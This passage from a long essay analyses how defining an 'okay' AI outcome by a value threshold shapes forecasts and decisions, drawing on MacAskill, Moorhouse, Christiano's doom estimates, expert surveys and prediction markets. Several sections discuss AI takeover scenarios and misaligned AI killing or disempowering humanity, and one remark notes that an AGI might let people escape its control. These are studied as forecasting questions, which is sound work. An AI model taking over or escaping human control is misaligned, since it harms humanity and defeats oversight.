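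The argument for clustering holds only if the best use of resources is far better than what future people are likely to do with them. It isn't enough that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, because people can aim for the rare valuable ones. General Motors makes working cars even though hardly any of the ways to arrange metal produce one.

Bertrand Russell's praise of love and the survey of intense experiences suggest that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Psychologists have some evidence against this. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow the same rule. Both views could be right if the rule applies only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but still vastly better than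 eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible for any mind, and your life is neutral the rest of the time. Three days is a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. MacAskill and Assadi think the first is better or not clearly worse.

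MacAskill and Assadi don't put much weight on this, because our imagination may be too limited. There is a good evolutionary reason for extreme pain to be easier to cause than extreme joy. An animal can be killed in a minute and lose all its chances of reproducing, but nothing that happens in a minute can help it nearly as much. A mind designed for happiness might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. They end up agnostic about whether the best uses are so much better than the others.

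### Dividing the galaxies

Even if valorium is a million times better than anything else, the future can fall between the two clusters if different groups control different galaxies. On a linear view, the future is worth about 15% of the maximum if valorium makers control 15% of the galaxies and about 25% if they control 25%, and only the second outcome passes Yudkowsky's threshold. Individuals may also divide their resources between selfish and moral uses, which creates more futures in the middle.

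A division like this could last. MacAskill and Assadi think that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The first groups to settle the galaxies might then keep them forever.

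On a bounded view, division matters less, provided that the other groups don't use their galaxies to create suffering.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that dividing territory among many groups could make futures more alike. If thousands of groups each developed independently, good and bad territories would average out, and every future that avoided extinction would have about the same total value. The most important task would then be to avoid extinction before the division.

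The table shows a simple example that tests this on a linear view. The universe is divided into one or more equal territories, each of which independently has a 10% chance of being ideal and is otherwise worthless. The expected value is 10% of the maximum in every row.

| Number of territories | Chance of reaching 5% of the maximum | Chance of reaching 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
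| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With one territory, Dichotomy is true and the 5% and 20% thresholds give the same answer. With ten, they give different answers. With a thousand, the reader is right that the totals are nearly equal, but they cluster around 10% rather than near the top, so nearly every future passes at 5% and fails at 20%.

Even with fine division, we could still influence the average. If better values had more support when people divided up the galaxies, each territory might have a 25% chance of being ideal instead of 10%, and nearly every future would pass. Averaging would have less effect if a few founders or copies of the same AI shaped all the territories, because the territories would then tend to succeed or fail together.

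MacAskill and Assadi argue that AGI could make institutions permanent, so such differences might not disappear even over millions of years. A digital mind can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with earlier versions to check that its goals haven't changed. Extinction may therefore not be the only event with permanent effects, even though wars and dictatorships have always ended. A dictator who seized power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and might have AGI by then.

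One commenter doubted that even an AGI could keep its goals fixed for so long, because new evidence might change the meaning of the concepts in those goals. An AGI that sometimes acted at random might also eventually let people escape its control. Permanent institutions are therefore uncertain, but MacAskill and Assadi think they are at least as likely as extinction this century.

### Being unsure about the shape

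Nobody knows whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit, or how much better the best uses of resources are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with differently shaped ones puts more probability in the middle.

The share of futures we should expect in the middle depends on how confident we are in Dichotomy, the view that likely futures cluster near the top and the bottom. Someone might be 50% confident in Dichotomy and otherwise expect values to be spread evenly. An even spread puts 89% of futures between 1% and 90% of the maximum, so this person should put about 45% of futures there. At 90% confidence in Dichotomy, the figure falls to about 9%, and the exact threshold for "okay" matters much less.

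When deciding what to do, we might get around this argument by giving Dichotomy extra weight if the best futures are far more valuable when it is true. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning has no clear stopping point. A person who gives extra weight to the view that the best uses are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones should give even more to the view that they are 100,000 times as good, and more again to a factor of ten billion. Unless their confidence falls as fast as the factors grow, the most extreme views will dominate. As with averaging across moral views, this isn't a problem for a trader who only has to estimate the chance of passing a threshold.

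### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some readers thought that MacAskill and Assadi attacked a stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. Bostrom described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. We should judge a rule of thumb by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules, since it can't be true or false.

The paper's version is demanding because it requires that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action with nearly the best overall effect also be nearly the best at preventing catastrophe. As an illustration, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit would need at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from preventing catastrophe. A single important exception refutes that claim, though a rule of thumb can be useful despite many exceptions.

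Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but they are less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a good practical reason to use the rule, but it doesn't show that following the rule always helps. For example, an authoritarian world government might remove a small risk of extinction and still make the future worse overall.

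One of the same readers proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most permanent mistakes might leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. Under Maxipok, we should then prevent most permanent mistakes. The reader accepted some exceptions, such as an equal division of the universe between one civilisation that uses its half well and another that doesn't.

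This version is much easier to believe, but it protects Maxipok partly by counting more futures as catastrophes. If a loss of 90% is drastic, then a peaceful, happy civilisation in 9% of the galaxies is an existential catastrophe on a linear view. This version also leaves open how good the other futures are. If many of them are worth between 15% and 50% of the maximum, it still matters a lot where we put the threshold.

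### Value as a product of five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model in which futures don't form two clusters. It assumes that one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, people might treat digital minds as property and leave them far worse off than they could have been. Or people might give them full voting rights and soon be outvoted, because digital minds can multiply much faster than humans. On some moral views, that would mean losing nearly everything worth having.

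Their model calculates the value of a future by multiplying several factors together. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07.

With five factors, the mean value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Moorhouse and MacAskill give about 0.48 as the best feasible value, which is the 99.9th percentile. The chance that a future is worth more than v is

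1 − v × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln(v).

To pass Yudkowsky's threshold, a future needs a value of at least 0.096, which is 20% of 0.48. L is then 2.343, and the five terms in the brackets add up to 9.49. Multiplying that sum by 0.096 gives 0.911, the share of futures that fall short, so about 9% pass. By the same calculation, 62% of futures pass a threshold of 1% of the best, 1.5% pass at 50%, and 0.2% pass at 90%.

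Their formal definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. This makes every threshold harder to pass, as the second column of the table shows. In the last two columns, the factors are distributed differently. In one, a civilisation always scores the same on all five factors. In the other, each factor is independently either 0 or 1, with equal probability.

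| Threshold, as a share of the best | Independent factors, best at 0.48 | Independent factors, best at 0.64 | Factors always equal | Each factor 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 57% | 60% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 6% | 28% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 2% | 3% |

In the original model, futures cluster near the bottom and become steadily rarer towards the top. The median future is about 2% as good as the best attainable one. Raising the threshold from 1% to 20% makes a future about seven times less likely to meet it, so Yudkowsky's choice of threshold matters a great deal.

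The pass rates at 20% and above are low largely because the factors are assumed to be independent, which makes good results on all five unlikely. But a wise and careful civilisation would probably do well on several factors at once. If the factors always matched, three times as many futures would pass at 20%, and nearly nine times as many at 50%. Some factors may instead conflict, as when giving power to digital minds takes it away from humans, and this would make good futures rarer.

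The number of factors is just as uncertain. With the best future still at the 99.9th percentile, about half of all futures pass the 20% threshold if there are two independent factors, but only 2% pass if there are ten.

Multiplication doesn't rule out Dichotomy either. When each factor is either 0 or 1, one future in 32 is perfect and the others are worthless, so the same 3% of futures pass whatever the threshold. Whether the choice of 20% matters depends on how often civilisations get the important questions partly right, rather than entirely right or entirely wrong.

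## How the threshold changes forecasts and decisions

People who worry about AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability that it ends in disaster, but many don't define the disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one of several works that criticize this, lists existential catastrophe, human extinction and permanent disempowerment as meanings in current use. The table applies three possible definitions to four futures, on a linear view.

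| Future | Humans go extinct | AI kills at least 10% of people | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, then builds a happy civilisation worth 50% of the maximum | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI wastes the galaxies but leaves people a common-sense utopia around the Sun | No | No | Yes |
| AI kills a billion people, and the survivors' descendants reach 60% | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody loses control of AI, but humanity reaches only 10% | No | No | No |

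None of the four is okay by Yudkowsky's definition, because two fall below the floor and the other two miss the 20% threshold. Each is one way of failing to be okay, so the probability of that failure should be at least as high as the probability of any of the four. Someone who gives an okay outcome a 30% chance may think extinction is 70% likely or almost impossible.

### The same person, several numbers

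In 2023 Paul Christiano published a set of guesses that separated the events more carefully than most people do. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* arranges the guesses as a diagram. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | What makes up the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
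| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from extinction by other causes, 15% from everything else |

A journalist could truthfully report Christiano's probability of doom as 20% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" includes futures in which most people survive but humanity's prospects are permanently worse.

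Neither number is his chance of missing an okay outcome. A future in which most humans die does not meet the floor, so an okay outcome can be at most 80% likely. Some of the futures covered by the 26 points might still be okay, since Christiano thought that a few kinds of unaligned AI could do a lot of good with the universe. Humanity could also avoid every irreversible mistake on his list but use its options so badly that it never reaches 20% of the best attainable future. His guesses are therefore consistent with almost any probability of an okay outcome up to 80%.

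He also warned that his numbers had only half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. The numbers take into account the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. If nobody made any effort, he would put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% instead of 15%. Someone who replied to him put the chance of disaster above 95% if governance failed, but that estimate can't be compared directly with the 22% figure, which doesn't assume that governance fails.

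These estimates are now old. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds more urgent, but it has no percentage and refers to a different event from those in the table, so it can't replace any of the rows.

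Other recent estimates concern extinction alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The summary at the top of the article shortens the period to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. In interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts and spoke mostly to safety staff, so the estimates are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes.

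People can seem to disagree more than they do when they are forecasting different events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares two estimates of human extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 5%, including about three percentage points from AI, while Toby Ord put it at one in six, including about ten points from AI. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where people survive but lose nearly everything worth having. This may explain some of the gap between the AI figures.

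Two people can also nearly agree about the chance of extinction but disagree widely about the chance of doom, meaning a disastrous future. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. One of his critics puts extinction by 2050 at 10% but doom at 60%, five times Buterin's figure.

Forecasters usually choose an observable event so that they can check their predictions. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. In their bet on the end of the world, Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". That condition is easy to check, but Caplan would win even if only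 a few hundred people were left on a reserve.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known poll of the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026.

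In the main question about disaster, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the question and gives this wording. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the new round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question. Across all 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

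The question combines extinction with a kind of disempowerment, and each researcher has to decide what counts as "similarly" severe. Someone who gives extinction a 2% probability and a comfortable but powerless future a 20% probability could answer 2% or 22% with the same forecast, depending on whether they count the second as similarly severe. The median could therefore have doubled because researchers came to see extinction as more likely, because they came to see disempowerment as more likely, or because they changed their minds about whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction.

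AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at every task. Researchers divide 100% probability among five options, which run from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces these options. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to the "extremely bad" option.

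The survey's example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, and common-sense utopia would easily qualify. So a researcher could assign a 90% probability to an "extremely good" outcome and, on a linear view, still consider an okay outcome unlikely.

Small differences in wording have had large effects in this survey. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines were 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. AI Impacts couldn't explain most of that 56-year gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard whose average answer to the question about disaster was 50.5%. Most of the difference from the researchers' answer probably came from who chose to attend, but the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded"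 to the question.

The survey answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, but people with very different estimates of the danger could share that policy preference.

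### Surviving AI and doing well out of it

Yudkowsky copied the format of his market from *If we survive general artificial intelligence, what will be the reason?*, a Manifold question by the trader Isaac King, but changed the condition from survival to an okay outcome. This change can affect every price even if traders agree on all the facts.

Suppose that humanity survives in 50 out of 100 equally likely futures, for one of three reasons:

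| Reason for survival | Futures | Okay futures | Price if the condition is survival | Price if the condition is an okay outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment works | 20 | 16 | 40% | 80% |
| A misaligned AI cares about people slightly | 20 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Humanity delays AI and grows wiser | 10 | 4 | 20% | 20% |

An AI's slight concern for people is a leading explanation of survival here, but it doesn't explain an okay outcome. We could learn something by comparing two markets if they had identical lists of explanations and sensible prices. The price of "alignment works" doubles from one column to the other because a future in which people survive for this reason is twice as likely to be okay as the average future in which they survive (80% against 40%). Both prices are conditional, though, so we can't learn from either market how likely survival is.

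Even that comparison fails when the lists of answers differ. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has only a few broad answers. In September 2025, a long slump in AI progress led at 33%, followed by benign superintelligence at 27% and a moratorium at 17%, with 23% for everything else. Benign superintelligence covers at least half a dozen of Yudkowsky's answers, so its 27% can't be compared with the 19% for his answer J. A slump keeps people alive until 2035 by postponing AGI, so the 33% doesn't indicate how AGI will turn out.

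The catch-all answers aren't comparable either. On Manifold, Yudkowsky's option for "something wonderful" carries a note that its meaning may change if he adds other answers. A catch-all at 23% on a list of three stories doesn't show that its traders are more open to surprises than those who put one at 16% on a list of fifteen.

At least one prediction market tries to estimate the missing total. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* promises a poll, in 2100, of philosophers, AI professionals, superintelligences and anyone else who might count as an expert. The poll will ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The market's 17 traders expected the answer to be 38%. However, only survivors can take part, and they may be inclined to underestimate how great the danger was.

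As one reader of Kendiukhov pointed out, nobody can collect winnings from a market on how AI will kill everyone, so its prices amount to an opinion poll in which richer players have more votes.

### A safe plan and an ambitious one

Where the threshold is set matters most when people use it to choose between plans. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe plan with an ambitious one. The safe plan has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

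The table shows both plans' scores on the three moral views from Forethought's earlier example. A near-best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other two. The dystopia is worth −1, except on the view with no lower limit, where it is worth −10,000.

| Moral view | Safe plan: chance of reaching 20% | Ambitious plan: chance of reaching 20% | Safe plan: expected value | Ambitious plan: expected value |
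|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds (linear) | 5% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 95% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 95% | 70% | 0.77 | −999.3 |

In each row, the plan more likely to pass the threshold also has the higher expected value. Someone who used the threshold to choose between plans would therefore choose well on all three views, but partly by luck.

Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.3 and the dystopia −1. The safe plan still passes 95% of the time, because 0.3 is above the threshold, but its expected value is now only 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32, about half that of the ambitious plan. The two methods disagree whenever common-sense utopia is worth between 0.2 and 0.61. Raising the threshold to 61% would make the methods agree for these two plans, but another pair of plans would require a different threshold.

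The threshold is more misleading in the last row. It puts the safe plan only 25 percentage points ahead, although on this view the ambitious plan is terrible. If the ambitious plan were improved to have a 99% chance of a near-best future and a 1% chance of dystopia, it would pass more often than the safe plan, 99% against 95%, but its expected value would be about −99. To match the safe plan's expected value of 0.77, its chance of dystopia would have to fall to about one in 43,000.

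Uncertainty about ethics widens the difference between the two methods. If each view has a one-third chance of being right, the safe plan has a 65% chance of passing and the ambitious plan has a 70% chance, so the ambitious plan wins narrowly. Averaging the expected values in the table gives 0.53 for the safe plan and −333 for the ambitious one.

That average depends on setting the best future at 1 on every view, which, as Moorhouse and MacAskill explained, is arbitrary. If we make the worst future equally bad on all three views, the ambitious plan wins by 0.37 to 0.27. If we compare the views in pairs, it wins by about 1,667 to 167. A threshold avoids the dispute over how much is at stake on each view, because it only requires judging whether an outcome passes on each one. But it does so by ignoring those stakes.

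### What a threshold leaves out

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. One would raise the value of the future from 19% of the maximum to 21%, and the other would raise it from 25% to 90%. If the foundation cares only about the chance of an okay outcome, it will choose the first project because only that one crosses the threshold, even though the second would add more than 30 times as much value.

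The foundation would also make some strange choices about risk. It would trade a guaranteed future worth 15% for a coin toss between one worth 20% and an empty universe, even though this lowers the expected value to 10%. Once it had secured 20%, it would refuse to exchange that for a 99% chance of a perfect future and a 1% chance of one worth 19%.

All futures below the threshold count the same, so an empty universe scores no better than one where trillions of people suffer for as long as the stars last. A plan with a 51% chance of an okay future and a 49% chance of creating a hell would rank above a plan with a 50% chance of an okay future and a 50% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky's floor doesn't fix this, because it also only sorts futures into those that pass and those that fail.

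*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example where a good pass rate leads to the wrong choice. In the example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. This government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5% at every later date.

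If the future without a world government is worth V when people survive, its expected value is 0.99V. With the world government, the expected value is 0.95V. The world government is therefore worse, although following Maxipok would mean accepting it, because Maxipok is the rule of making survival with our potential intact as likely as possible.

Which option a 20% threshold favours depends on V. If V is 50%, the world government lowers it to 47.5%, which still passes, so the chance of passing rises from 99% to 100% and the threshold favours the worse option. If V is 20.5%, the world government lowers it to just under 19.5%, and the chance of passing falls from 99% to zero. If V is equally likely to be anything from zero to the maximum, the chance of passing is 79.2% without a world government and 78.9% with one. The threshold then favours the better option, but narrowly, because the 5% loss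 counts only in the few futures it pushes below 20%.

People alive now could reasonably see the case differently, because a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. Someone who gives priority to securing a minimum acceptable outcome might accept a less free future to prevent those deaths. The example also assumes the loss is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends writing expiry dates into major treaties, so they lapse unless governments renew them. A world government that dissolved once the danger had passed might save those lives and lose almost none of the future's value.

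### Surviving or flourishing

MacAskill argues that people pay too little attention to how good the future will be if we survive. In a second example, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that if it does, the future will be worth on average 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible one.

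If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best attainable one, the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk.

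With S as the chance of survival and F as the average value of surviving futures, the ratio between the two possible gains is

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F].

The ratio is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. It is a weak guide on its own because changing the inputs by a few points moves it so much. It also compares complete solutions to two problems, and we are not close to completely solving either. MacAskill accepts that improving the future may be much harder than protecting it, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work deserve similar priority.

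He adds that saving the world is worth less than it first seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. For example, suppose half of all possible worlds are careful, with a 5% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 15% of the best attainable one, and half are reckless, with a 35% risk and a future worth 5%. Then 80% of worlds survive, and their futures are worth about 11% on average. Multiplying the 20% risk by 11% suggests that removing the risk would gain 2.2 points. The real gain is 1.25 points, because most of the worlds saved would be reckless.

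The effect of a 20% threshold in this case depends on how value is distributed around the average of 10%. If every surviving future is worth exactly 10%, none is okay. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then leave the chance of an okay outcome at zero, while doubling the value of these futures would raise it to 80%. But if futures cluster at the two ends of the scale, with one surviving future in ten ideal and the others worthless, the chance of an okay outcome is 8%. This is the same as the expected value, so using the threshold leads to the same advice as MacAskill's calculation.

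### Why people use a threshold anyway

To calculate expected value, you have to assign a value to every possible future, and people will not agree on those values. People who hold any of the three views in Forethought's example can still agree that extinction fails a 20% threshold and a near-best future passes. If a plan's likely outcomes are mostly one or the other, its supporters and critics can discuss its chance of passing without first agreeing on ethics.

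A yes-or-no question also lets us score forecasters. If someone gives 100 events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them should happen. We can't do a similar check on a forecast that the future will be worth 34% of the maximum. But whether an outcome is okay is almost as hard to check, and AGI will probably happen only once. The thresholds that work best for forecasting are cruder, such as whether there are humans on the Earth's surface, and they leave out most of what people care about.

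Using several thresholds recovers some of the information that a single threshold loses. Suppose no future has negative value, and the chance of reaching 20% of the maximum is one half. The expected value could be from 10% to 60% of the maximum. If we also know that the chance of reaching 50% is one in five, the range narrows to between 16% and 45%. With every threshold from zero to 100%, we would know the expected value exactly, because it equals the average of all the chances of passing. Futures with negative value would need thresholds below zero.

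Forecasters would tell us far more if, instead of a single p(doom), they gave separate probabilities for human survival, for reaching 1%, 20% and 50% of the attainable value, and for a future worse than extinction. Christiano's separate guesses were a step in that direction.

### Aiming for a good position instead

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes a different kind of target for decisions. He suggests that humanity aim for "viatopia" (roughly, "by way of this place"), a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Humanity could pursue this before knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will help.

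MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians work out the ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their ideals repellent. Others fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks the piecemeal approach won't be enough during the arrival of superintelligence, because many enormous problems will come at once and people will need a way to decide which matter most. For example, they will have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first.

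MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People should be able to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and many possible futures should remain open. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity debates what the best society would be. MacAskill no longer thinks this period has to be long, since superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

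A society qualifies as a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, our present expected value is 8%, so it would have to rise about sixfold. Unlike Yudkowsky's 20% threshold, this one applies to the average value of all the futures that might follow. The full gain from raising a possible future from 25% to 90% therefore counts, and a risk of dystopia lowers a society's expected value more than an equal risk of extinction does.

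Moral disagreement affects this measure as well. A society with the ambitious plan's odds would count as a viatopia on the linear view, with an expected value of 0.6, despite a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. This fits poorly with the list, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe. A society with the safe plan's odds would fail on the linear view, with an expected value of 0.05, but pass easily on both bounded views. The list is therefore a more useful guide to action than the expected value, because people with any of these views have reason to want peace, knowledge and time to think.

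One reader of the essay objected that if people could productively discuss where to go, they would already have done so. MacAskill's proposal requires less agreement than a utopia does, but still some, and a person who is certain that their religion describes the ideal society has little reason to keep other futures open. Another reader wondered whether society should stay in a viatopia for ever, always ready to change its mind. On MacAskill's definition, it could do so only if it also made good use of the galaxies along the way, since a civilisation that kept every option open and never took one would achieve very little of the possible value.
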